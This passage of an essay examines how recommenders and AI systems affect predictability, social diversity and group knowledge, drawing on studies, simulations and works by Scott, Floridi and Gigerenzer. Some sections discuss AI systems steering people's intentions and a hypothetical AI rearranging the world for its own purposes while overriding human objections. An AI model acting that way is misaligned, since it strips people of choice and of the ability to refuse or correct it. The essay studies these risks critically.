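Randomised experiments on large platforms have produced conflicting results on whether recommendations increase or reduce the variety of what people consume. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this work, cites a 2018 study by Lee and Hosanagar as evidence that recommendations can lead individuals to explore more while concentrating total demand on fewer products. It also cites a 2020 study of Spotify by Holtz and colleagues as evidence that recommendations can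 reduce the variety of what people listen to. The results may differ because of the products, the recommenders or the way each team measured variety.

The main recent study of political attitudes in their review, a large experiment published by Guess and colleagues in 2023, found no short-term filter-bubble effect, meaning no sign that personalised feeds were trapping people in one set of views. This is evidence against a feed quickly changing people's politics, but weaker evidence against slow change. Suppose a feed moved opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month. An experiment with 10,000 people in each of two groups can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, so it would probably miss the change of 0.03 after three months. Over five years, the same monthly drift would add up to a large change of 0.6 standard deviations.

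Attitudes are also only indirectly related to predictability. Someone whose answers to a political survey haven't changed may still have started watching one kind of video more regularly.

### Simulated feedback loops

Experiments rarely last for years, so researchers also simulate what happens when a recommender learns from choices it has influenced. These simulations start from real purchase or listening records, but a model generates everything after that.

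*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. Individual shoppers' purchases became more varied, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, while total demand concentrated on a few popular items. Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the recommender system.

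The same group's 2026 paper revises the finding about individuals. It simulates eight kinds of recommender using data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At each choice, a simulated user takes one of 20 recommended items with a fixed probability, which the researchers set from zero to one. Otherwise she picks from a list of generally popular items, items she has chosen before, and a few that are new to her. The recommender retrains every month for two simulated years.

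At the end of the two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally consumed a wider variety of items, though the difference was slight in the Amazon data and clear only in the Last.fm data. But when Barlacchi and colleagues held reliance fixed and followed users over time, individual variety fell month after month, with every recommender and in both datasets. They conclude that the apparent gain in variety is illusory.

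That conclusion seems too strong. Variety also fell when reliance was zero, so something other than following recommendations must cause at least part of the decline. The rule for unassisted choices is a likely cause, since under it people often repeat earlier choices. To find the effect of recommendations, we have to compare, at the same date, users who follow them with users who don't. Suppose a variety score falls from 80 to 60 without recommendations and from 90 to 70 with them. The people who followed recommendations still end up with more variety.

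Barlacchi and colleagues measure how concentrated a person's choices are with the Gini coefficient, which also needs careful interpretation. It runs from 0 when she has chosen all her items equally often to nearly 1 when a few items dominate. It includes only items she has chosen at least once, so someone who buys two things equally often gets the same score as someone who buys 20 things equally often. Someone who has made only a few purchases also tends to look varied until she starts repeating them. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that one recommender improved the scores of Last.fm users mainly by spreading their attention over artists they already played, rather than by getting them to explore new ones.

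Barlacchi and colleagues measure similarity between users separately, dividing the number of items two people have both chosen by the number at least one of them has chosen. In the Amazon simulation, average similarity more than doubled under three of the recommenders as reliance on them rose from zero to 100%. One of these three, SpectralCF, increasingly concentrated demand on the most popular items. As reliance on it rose from 20% to 80%, coffee purchases rose by 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86%.

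Recommenders can make shoppers much more alike but have little effect on music listeners. In the Last.fm simulation, no recommender raised similarity by more than about 15%, and one that suggests items similar to a user's past choices lowered it slightly. Last.fm users had 9,254 artists to choose from, compared with 1,448 items for the Amazon customers, so their choices overlapped less to begin with.

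The share of posts an algorithm supplies may matter as well as the type of algorithm. Wang and Chang simulated a feed that mixes posts from a user's network with posts chosen to match her interests. Suppose her friends post about health 90% of the time and defence 10% of the time, while the algorithm has inferred that she wants the reverse. Either source alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but an even blend of the two has an entropy of one bit. In their main simulation, variety was highest when the algorithm supplied about 12% of the posts. Above about 35%, the feed was less varied than one without an algorithm. These figures depend on Wang and Chang's assumption that people don't form networks around topics. If friends shared narrower interests, an algorithm might also add variety when it supplied a larger share of the posts.

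None of these simulations measures predictability directly, but one comes close. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, gave simulated users confirmation bias, a tendency to approve of what matches their existing tastes. If $s$ is the match between a user and an item, from −1 to 1, and $\beta$ is the strength of the bias, the chance that she approves is

$$p = \frac{(1+s)^\beta}{(1+s)^\beta + (1-s)^\beta}$$

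For an item with a match of 0.5, the chance of approval is 75% if $\beta$ is 1 and 90% if $\beta$ is 2. Each approval moves the user's tastes towards the item, and each rejection moves them away. In simulations based on two product-review sites, the recommended items became less varied while their match to users' tastes improved. By the formula, a closer match makes approval more certain, so these users became easier to predict.

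The loss of variety and the growing similarity between users, which Tang and colleagues describe as inevitable, follow from assumptions about how people react. Their proof that two users grow more alike covers only pairs who already lean strongly enough toward the same category. The formula also doesn't allow for a user getting bored, or turning down something she likes because she doesn't want to see more of it.

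### When users steer the algorithm

Real people turn down things they like for that reason. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player that 657 people used for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. The player chose every song at random, so neither the songs nor people's tastes can explain the difference.

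Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the tastes of the general public. This changed almost every kind of behaviour they measured, which suggests that people were acting with their future recommendations in mind. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored songs or posts they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

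Two short sessions with an online panel can't show how often people do this in daily life. The result still complicates the studies above, which treat behaviour as a record of what people want. A woman with one account for work and another for parties appears in a platform's data as two narrow, predictable listeners rather than one with varied tastes. And if a platform announced that it would start counting likes, millions of people might press the button more often, which could make a model of their clicks more or less accurate even though their tastes hadn't changed.

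### A test of Russell's claim

To test whether recommenders gain by making people more predictable, researchers would have to vary how far ahead the recommender looks. They could randomly assign users to one of two systems for at least a year. Both systems would have the same catalogue, kind of model and amount of data, but one would learn only from the immediate response to each recommendation, and the other from use over several months. Each would have to learn only from its own group. On a social network, researchers should assign whole communities rather than individual users, because otherwise people in one group would pass posts to friends in the other.

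The researchers would also have to measure predictability away from the platform. If a system shows someone only football clips, her clicks will be easy to predict, even if she would choose something else given the chance. Once a month, the researchers could offer everyone the same wide menu of films, articles or songs, chosen without the recommender, and promise truthfully that their choices won't affect what they see later. An independent model would then predict each person's choices from her earlier choices on these menus, using the same amount of history for everyone. The model's average surprisal, which is higher when people make choices it gave a low probability, would measure how unpredictable they are. The same data would also show how varied each person's choices were and how much different people's choices overlapped.

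Suppose each person's average surprise is measured, the standard deviation across people is 0.5 bits, and the long-horizon system lowers the mean by 0.02 bits. Detecting this reliably would take about 10,000 people in each group. A large platform has many more users than that, but it may be hard to keep so many people in a study for a year.

If the long-horizon group became more predictable on the menus than the short-horizon group, the next step would be to move everyone to the same recommender for a few months. A difference that lasted would suggest that people's preferences had changed, whereas one that faded quickly would look more like a passing habit. If both groups became more predictable than another group given random recommendations, and by the same amount, the change would come from recommendation itself and not from the recommender's longer horizon.

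Russell's claim also requires that the system benefits. The period on a shared recommender would also show whether people from the long-horizon group click more than the others. If they did, and the extra clicks came mostly from people who had become more predictable, that would support the claim fairly strongly. If they clicked more without being more predictable, the system would have changed its users in some other way that increased clicks.

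No published experiment appears to have done this. YouTube, Kuaishou and Spotify have tried recommenders with longer horizons on real users, but their papers report how much people used the service. A platform already running such a comparison could add the missing measurement by inviting some users in each group to choose from the monthly menu. It would have to warn them that the study might affect their tastes, and both groups would need the same warning because people change their behaviour when they learn how an algorithm works.

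## What happens to social diversity when the world is arranged for machines?

Arranging the world for machines can reduce social diversity, meaning the variety in people's ways of life, institutions and local practices. The danger is greatest where people can't practically opt out. So far, people have done nearly all of this arranging themselves.

### Enveloping

A person washing dishes by hand looks at each plate, picks it up and scrubs wherever it is dirty. A dishwasher can't do any of this, so its racks hold the plates at fixed angles in a sealed box and it sprays them all with hot water and detergent, dirty or not. This works because the designers built an enclosed space in which spraying is enough.

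The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls this "enveloping", after "envelope", the robotics term for the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher comes with its own envelope, and factories have long contained larger ones. Floridi thought driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because anyone had built an intelligent machine.

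Floridi's later work describes enveloping as turning difficult tasks, which take skill, into complex ones, which may take many more steps but need less skill at each. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens a debate about this work, in which Massimo Durante applies Floridi's contrast between chess and football to politics. The rules of chess define every possible move, while the rules of football only forbid some of the things players might do. Durante expects machines to predict people better where rules work like those of chess. For example, an online form might offer five reasons for missing an appointment, where a receptionist could have listened to the whole story. The form can pass on at most 2.3 bits about a person's reason, however many reasons people really have.

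Even a dishwasher changes which dishes people buy. It ruins wooden bowls and hand-painted cups, so its owners tend to choose other kinds. The loss is small as long as they can still wash a favourite bowl by hand. It becomes larger if shops stop selling such bowls, because then people without dishwashers can't buy them either.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale:

1. A machine works in tests but fails in an open setting, where it meets things it can't handle.
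2. The people who want to use it change the setting.
3. The machine becomes useful enough that more people rely on it, and it becomes expensive to keep places that don't suit it.
4. People who never chose the machine have to adapt to it.

None of these steps requires a machine with goals, and Floridi dismisses talk of a superintelligent AI taking over. He worries instead that people may have to adjust to their technologies because nothing else works as well. *Enveloping the World* describes the trend as cumulative, with more sensors, documents and connected devices every day, but also presents it as a great opportunity. Whether the third step leads to the fourth depends on how easily people can do without the machine.

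### Gigerenzer's stable worlds

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer offers an explanation of why people would change the setting. His stable-world principle, described in *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023), is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. Human behaviour, unlike chess, often isn't stable in this sense.

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor about flu. Google's engineers tested 450 million models and chose one with 45 variables. It had learned flu's winter pattern, so it underestimated visits for months after swine flu arrived in spring 2009. A later version with about 160 variables overestimated them in 100 of 108 weeks. Gigerenzer compares Google's system with a rule that predicts the same figure as the week before. From 2007 to 2015, the rule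 had an average error of 9%, compared with 20% for Google's system.

In an interview reprinted as Kanebridge News' *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, Gigerenzer concludes that "we have to make the world more predictable" to get the most out of AI. He applies this to cars in Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, where he doubts that we will get cars that can drive themselves anywhere but expects some that can in restricted areas. Such cars would need a stable environment and more predictable people, and he thinks that humans may eventually no longer be allowed to drive.

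The flu example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the principle alone. Nobody could make flu more regular, and the better response was to use a simpler tool than Google's. People have a reason to change the world instead only if that takes less effort than changing the tool, or if someone else bears the burden. Complex models also don't always predict worse in unstable situations. Gigerenzer reports another comparison in which a neural network beat the simple rule at forecasting flu three or four weeks ahead.

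### Warehouses and streets

Some warehouses, like the inside of a dishwasher, are arranged almost entirely to suit machines, but people also work in them. In many Amazon warehouses, flat robots slide under shelving units and carry them to workers at the edge of the floor. The robots navigate by reading coded stickers on the ground. Amazon keeps people out of the robots' area as far as possible, and a worker who has to enter it wears a vest that makes nearby robots slow down or stop.

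The floor is much simpler than a shop floor, but the shelves aren't. They hold a huge variety of goods, and workers put each item wherever there is room, so a toothbrush may lie next to a novel. Only the software tracks where everything is, so a worker's memory of where things belong, which would be valuable in an ordinary stockroom, is useless. Making a place easier for a machine can therefore make it harder for a person to understand.

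A warehouse owner pays for the changes and can pay people to work with them, but a street has no such owner. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That August the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that some technologists saw the unpredictability of people, rather than the cars, as the problem. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose fund had invested in a driverless-car company, said, "What we tell people is, 'Please be lawful and please be considerate.'" Streetsblog USA's *If Self-Driving Cars Can't Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn't Be on the Roads* (2018) criticised the idea as an attempt to shift blame onto pedestrians, but it also quoted the technical reason for it, which is that software is more likely to identify people at crosswalks, where road markings and lights provide clues.

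Crosswalks also reduce the number of places a car has to monitor. Suppose people are equally likely to cross a street at any of 200 points, a metre apart. The entropy of their position is about 7.6 bits, and it falls to one bit if they cross only at the two ends. But if 50,000 people each cross twice a day and have to walk an extra minute each time, they lose almost 1,700 hours a day in total, which the car company's accounts don't include.

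Ng's remarks were more reasonable than the headlines suggested. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes him as saying that many companies' cars could handle someone on a pogo stick at a crosswalk, and that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous anyway. But Ng also suggested working with the government to ask people to be considerate "rather than building AI to solve the pogo stick problem". Brooks wrote that he really hoped Ng hadn't said this. A post on Brad Templeton's blog, *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, takes the middle position that people have always adapted to new kinds of transport, for example by teaching children to look both ways, but that driverless cars have an absolute duty not to put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do.

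Customs about who gives way on the street are a form of social diversity, and they vary between neighbourhoods. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Brooks describes his own part of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the streets are narrow and have few marked crossings. People there expect to cross anywhere, and they and the drivers give way to each other. They often do this by making eye contact, he adds in IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*. A rule that everyone must use marked crossings would replace these varied customs with a single one. The rule might still be worthwhile if it saved enough lives, since local customs can be dangerous.

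The spread of cars is a precedent. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how American motoring groups popularised the word "jaywalker" in the early twentieth century and helped turn streets where people had walked, played and sold things into places mainly for cars. The cars' usefulness and their owners' influence were enough to bring about this change, even though the cars had no intelligence.

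Driverless taxis have not needed a similar campaign. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Meanwhile, jaywalking laws have loosened in some places, largely because of concern about unequal policing. Since 2023, police in California have been able to stop someone for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City passed a law legalising it in 2024.

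Waymo's cars do need preparation. The company maps each area in detail, limits the service to mapped areas, and employs people who can advise a car remotely when its software can't work out how to proceed. But mapping a street doesn't change it, just as Kirsh's labels on cupboard doors don't change what is inside. Starting in a city with wide roads and little snow is like Kirsh's beaver choosing an easier stream. So Gigerenzer was right that the cars would work in restricted areas, but so far they haven't required the people there to become more predictable.

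Better machines can reduce the need for enveloping in warehouses too. In 2022 Amazon introduced Proteus, a robot that can move among workers without a fenced-off floor. The pressure to rearrange the world may therefore be strongest when a machine is worth using but can't handle the world as it is.

Companies may want to restrict pedestrians even after self-driving cars can cope with them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *People vs. Self-Driving Cars*, the psychologist Peter Hancock points out that people can bully a self-driving car because they know it will avoid hitting them. If enough people stepped out in front of robotaxis, the cars might be safe but very slow, which would give their owners a commercial reason to ask for stricter rules about walking.

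### A forest with one kind of tree

Officials were arranging the world to suit their own methods long before computers existed. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how they make places and people "legible", meaning easy to count, tax and direct from a distance. His first example is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century.

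These states wanted a steady income from timber. An old forest made this hard to plan because it contained mixed species and ages. It also supplied local people with grazing, firewood, food and medicines, but those uses brought the treasury little and didn't appear in its tables. Foresters first learned to estimate the forest's timber by counting trees of a few standard sizes. Then they changed the forest to match the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, in many places nothing but Norway spruce.

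At first the results were excellent. A forester could predict the yield, crews with little training could cut the trees, and buyers got uniform logs. But a spruce takes about 80 years to mature, and the first generation grew in soil that the old forest had built up. The second generation grew worse. Scott cites an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. Storms and pests also did more damage where every tree was the same kind and age. Foresters eventually put out nest boxes for birds and raised ant colonies to replace some of what the old forest had provided.

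The simplification therefore looked like a success by the foresters' measure for longer than any of them lived. Better foresight might not have stopped them. If they had given each year 3% less weight than the one before, a loss of 100 a century after planting would have counted as about 5 when they planted the trees. The villagers' losses were immediate, but the foresters didn't measure them.

Scott's forest shows that simplification can make a system fragile, not that it must, since single-species plantations are still common and can be profitable. The forest is also an imperfect model for a society because people can object to what planners do. Scott applies the same analysis to planned cities, Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania, where planners treated people's existing ways of living much as the foresters had treated the undergrowth, as something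 to clear away.

### What people stand to lose

Scott's main argument about people concerns practical knowledge, which he calls *metis*. It runs as follows:

1. People who live and work in a place know things about it that no central record contains.
2. They keep this knowledge alive by using it.
3. When someone rearranges the place to suit a distant planner or a machine, people have fewer occasions to use it.
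4. Sooner or later something happens that the planner didn't foresee, and people need what they have forgotten.

One of Scott's examples is the advice to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. This works both in a warm valley and on a cold hillside, because the leaves come out when spring reaches each place. A single date in an official calendar would be wrong for one of the two places.

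The first premise is weaker for AI systems than it was for officials in Berlin. A system with sensors in every field could learn more about the soil than the farmer does. But the argument would still apply to the farmer, who would no longer know how to manage without the system if it failed or gave advice that served someone else.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society needs different "experiments of living" because nobody knows enough to say in advance which ways of life are best. People can copy what works for others, so even conventional people benefit from having eccentric neighbours. Suppose each new way of life has a 10% chance of being an improvement. A society that tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one improvement, compared with 19% for a society that tries two.

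This calculation assumes that people can recognise an improvement and are free to adopt it. It also treats every difference as an experiment, although some ways of life survive only because their members can't leave. We would probably miss few discoveries by losing a local custom about crossing the road, but we could miss many by losing different ways of bringing up children or running a town. Mill added that people who no longer see diversity soon become unable to imagine it. If he was right, we can't rely on people to notice the loss and complain.

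*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, by Mitelut and colleagues, defines agency as control over the world and argues that a person has less of it when another agent can predict their choices. It also argues that an AI system that serves people's current intentions will gradually change those intentions, since people form them partly in response to their surroundings. Over time, people would have fewer goals to choose from.

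Being predictable reduces people's control only when someone uses the prediction against them or to steer them. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose every game against someone who has noticed, and Hancock's cautious car loses out in the same way. But drivers who predictably keep to their side of the road get where they are going more easily.

Mitelut and colleagues support the second part of the argument with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally good in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, and an AI system recommends the best one and slightly raises its value. In one version, this push was only 1/200 as strong as the random changes. After 10,000 steps, the person was almost always choosing the same action, so the entropy of the choices fell from as much as two bits to nearly zero.

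A weak push can matter this much because random changes mostly cancel out. If each random change is one unit up or down, 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 units. A push of 1/200 of a unit, always in the same direction, adds up to 50 units over the same 10,000 changes. Mitelut and colleagues also tried fixing the system's knowledge of the person's original values, a remedy that others have proposed for recommenders. The choices narrowed anyway, much as myopic recommenders still shifted their users' tastes.

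The simulated person ended up with more reward than without the AI system, and had no preference for variety. So this is a harm only if options matter apart from the reward they bring. A commenter on the post objected that wanting good options is itself a typical human value, so a system that had learned human values would protect them. The reply was that human values are flexible enough for a system to trade this one away, and that designers should therefore give agency priority and probably keep it outside the ordinary optimisation. The simulation can't settle this disagreement. Giving the person some extra reward for varied choices would show how strong a preference for variety has to be to survive.

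Diversity could also suffer if institutions no longer needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work and cooperation. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, that need would disappear and people's deliberate influence would weaken. Institutions could then drift away from what people want, even if no AI system was seeking power.

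The argument's closest real example is the rentier state, which gets its money from oil or similar sources instead of taxes. Such a state can give less weight to what its citizens want. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the oil wealth can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped create them. The argument also assumes that AI systems will replace most human labour.

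Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems that create and spread culture to favour whatever is easy for them to understand and pass on. Governments may also prefer AI systems to human officials because the systems are more predictable, and laws may come to suit machines while becoming too complicated for citizens to understand.

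A culture can also have plenty of variety but little influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position, with more songs and stories than ever but little effect on how the world is run, and a measure of variety such as entropy would not detect the loss.

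### What can be said in reply

A shared standard can allow more variety than it removes. Because the shelving units in a robot warehouse have standard dimensions, the warehouse can deliver millions of different products to people who live in very different ways. People can use the same alphabet to write a prayer or a satire of it. This argument is good where a standard covers only the connections between people, as an electrical socket does, and leaves them to decide what to plug in. It is weaker where the standard covers the activity itself, as when neighbouring farms must all grow the same crop and gain nothing from the uniformity.

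People also want much of this predictability. They like trains that arrive on time and drivers who stop at red lights, and few miss washing every plate by hand. But people who want predictable trains may not want their own behavior to be made predictable. Their liking for predictability best justifies making people more regular when those people also benefit or at least have a say, and it does little to justify what happened to the villagers who lost their forest.

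Another reply comes from Scott himself, who argues that the worst disasters he describes required four things together: officials who had reorganised society to make it legible, an excessive faith in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist. A company selling dishwashers has at most the first. On this view, enveloping should remain fairly harmless in a democracy with competing firms, because people will refuse the changes they dislike.

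That is a fair objection to treating every standard form as the start of a disaster, but standardization can do harm without an authoritarian government. The spruce trees grew badly because of the soil, which would have been just as poor under an elected government. Scott also points out that large-scale capitalism makes things uniform too when that is profitable. And people can lose the ability to refuse without anyone forcing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of culture and social life runs through AI systems, doing without them will become increasingly difficult. Governments that do use force may gain the most. Gigerenzer told The Spectator Australia that AI works better in more controlled environments and is ideal for autocratic systems.

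### A simplifier that doesn't need consent

These replies mostly assume that people are doing the simplifying and that others can stop them. Suppose instead that a capable AI system is rearranging the world for its own purposes, and that it doesn't need anyone to buy from it, vote for it or work for it. No existing system is in this position.

Standards could still leave room for variety, as they did in Agre and Horswill's simulated kitchen. A system that needed clear roads and steady electricity would gain nothing from changing how people cook or pray. But the system would decide what the standards covered. If it gained even slightly from removing a practice, and its goal gave no weight to what the practice meant to people, nothing would protect the practice.

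The reply that people want predictability would be much weaker if the system did not need customers. Products that people dislike now tend to fail, so what people get depends partly on what they want. A system without customers would take people's wishes into account only if its designers had managed to build concern for them into its goal. Mitelut and colleagues would add that even this may not be enough if the system can change what people want.

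Scott's conditions become a warning rather than a reassurance if an AI system could override people's objections, because it would then be in the position of a state that uses force on a public that can't resist. It might also lack a limit that even the harshest states have had. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government has to staff its army and police with people who can refuse orders. Scott describes how collective farms and planned factories kept going only because people quietly broke the rules, traded informally and used knowledge that the plan ignored. Planners who depend on these people have to tolerate some of what they do, but a system that could replace them would not have to.

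Competence would provide limited protection. The foresters lost income because they didn't understand what the undergrowth did for the soil. A system that understood this would keep the undergrowth or find something else that did the same job. But competence wouldn't protect variety that matters only to people, such as a village's right to graze its animals or a neighbourhood's way of crossing the street.

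The most useful protection may therefore be to keep the alternatives working while people still have a say. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed culture comes from people and how complicated laws are becoming. Governments could also measure how much time and money it takes to see a doctor, run a shop or cross a town without using an AI system. If those amounts kept rising, people would be losing their ability to refuse AI systems, even if they all still used them by choice.

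## What happens to knowledge when the world grows more uniform?

A group that grows more uniform learns less reliably if its members also start making the same mistakes. Models of group learning support this, though some do so only under quite special conditions. The evidence on current AI systems is less settled. Language models give similar answers to many open questions, but researchers haven't established that these answers are less varied than people's would be, or that people know a narrower range of things as a result.

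### Independent errors

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A person who follows the majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the advisers always agree, perhaps because they all read the same newspaper, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Consulting eleven advisers raises the figure to 92% if they are independent, but leaves it at 70% if they always agree.

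The person also learns less from agreement when the advisers share a source. Three independent advisers are unanimous on 37% of questions and are right on 93% of those, so the person can act on unanimous advice and look further into everything else. Advisers with a shared source are unanimous on every question, including the 30% they get wrong.

Because of this, a more accurate source can make a group less accurate. If all three advisers switch to a source that is right 75% of the time, each of them improves, but the accuracy of their majority vote falls from 78.4% to 75%. The shared source would have to be right more than 78.4% of the time to outperform three independent advisers, and more than 92% of the time to outperform eleven.

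Independence makes a majority vote more accurate only if the advisers are right more often than not. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three independent advisers is right only 35% of the time. Advisers who differ in style, background or taste can still make the same mistakes, and then their variety doesn't make the vote more accurate.

### Agreeing too soon

A group can lose useful variety by sharing information too quickly. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old, well-understood treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so the last two try it and the first two stay with the old one. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than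 if it is better. When all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all then choose the old treatment, and because using it produces no evidence about the new one, nobody discovers the mistake.

In this example, the chance of two misleading results is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's trial, her estimate would have stayed at about 56%, and she would have run another trial.

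Zollman also simulated larger groups. Researchers who saw only two neighbours' results found the better option more often than those who saw everyone's, but they took much longer. Both misleading and good results stayed in one part of the group.

This advantage depends on how hard the problem is. In Zollman's simulations, the worse option succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. A researcher would need about a million trials for a difference that small to reach twice the standard error, compared with 100 trials if the better option succeeded 60% of the time. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with other settings. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the options were almost equally good, and otherwise it just slowed everyone down.

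Variety can also last too long. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that a group can maintain a division of labour either by limiting information or by having members with extreme beliefs. A group with both, he found, may never agree. Research on stomach ulcers is a common example of agreeing too soon. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and decades passed before others showed that they often do.

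An AI assistant that summarised new results for every researcher would make a field more like Zollman's fully connected group. Where effects are large and data are plentiful, this should speed up learning. In a small field looking for small effects, researchers could abandon promising work too early. The danger would be greater if the assistant misread the evidence in the same way for everyone, because collecting more data wouldn't correct the error.

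### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page made a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), that a team chosen at random from a diverse population could outperform a team of that population's best members. In their simulation, each problem solver looks for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, using three step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 12, 4 and 13 checks the point 12 places ahead, moves there if its value is higher, then tries a step of 4, and so on until no step helps. A team of ten random solvers did better than a team of the ten best of the 6,840 possible solvers.

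*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives two reasons for results like this. Members of a diverse team search in different directions, so they are less likely to get stuck in the same place. The best performers tend to use similar methods. When the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation, three of her ten best solvers used the same steps of 6, 10 and 17 in different orders.

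Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that wherever one gets stuck another can make progress, and that several copies of a solver do no better than one. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the conclusion does little more than restate these assumptions. Suppose there are six solvers, and someone rolls a die 50 times to choose a team. The team will almost certainly include all six, and a team with all six always succeeds. A second team is made up of the best 50 from 10,000 rolls. It will be 50 copies of the best solver, so it will sometimes fail. This doesn't apply to hiring people, since an employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant.

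Thompson also found that the theorem was false as Hong and Page stated it, although an extra assumption fixes it. To test whether diversity explained the simulation's result, she built teams as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median random team, so she attributes the result to randomness instead. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to arguments for democracy that rely on the theorem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is milder, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

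Whether diverse teams beat teams of the best performers depends on the problem. Hong and Page gave each point a random value, so doing well in one place was a poor guide to doing well elsewhere. In simulations where neighbouring points have similar values, which is closer to most real problems, teams of the best performers do better. But diverse teams can do better again with a larger pool of methods.

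So the theorem is not a reason to replace experts with a random committee. But Thompson's objection about copies has less force for AI systems, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model. Their answers may vary a little by chance, but if they share a blind spot, running more of them won't reveal it.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Each of the three advisers would have gained by switching to the better source, even though the switch made the majority less accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that the same thing can happen when firms compete. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. A firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use.

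Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The chances of hiring her are then as follows:

| Who uses the algorithm | First firm hires her | Second firm hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
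| Neither firm | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Only the first firm | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both firms | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had. When the algorithm ranks an outstanding candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas if they used separate recruiters, the second firm might still hire her after the first passed her over.

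Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though doing so lowers the total quality of the people they hire. The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

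In this model, monoculture causes a loss in ordinary conditions, whereas the usual worry is that a rare shock will hit everyone at once, as a single disease can destroy a field of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a separate harm to individuals, since a candidate the algorithm wrongly ranks low may be unable to find work anywhere.

A good enough algorithm still helps. If it ranked the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% and last 10%, the two firms together would hire her 90% of the time, more than 88%. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market with shared advice. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there, but leaves open how large the loss is in other models.

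### Knowledge collapse

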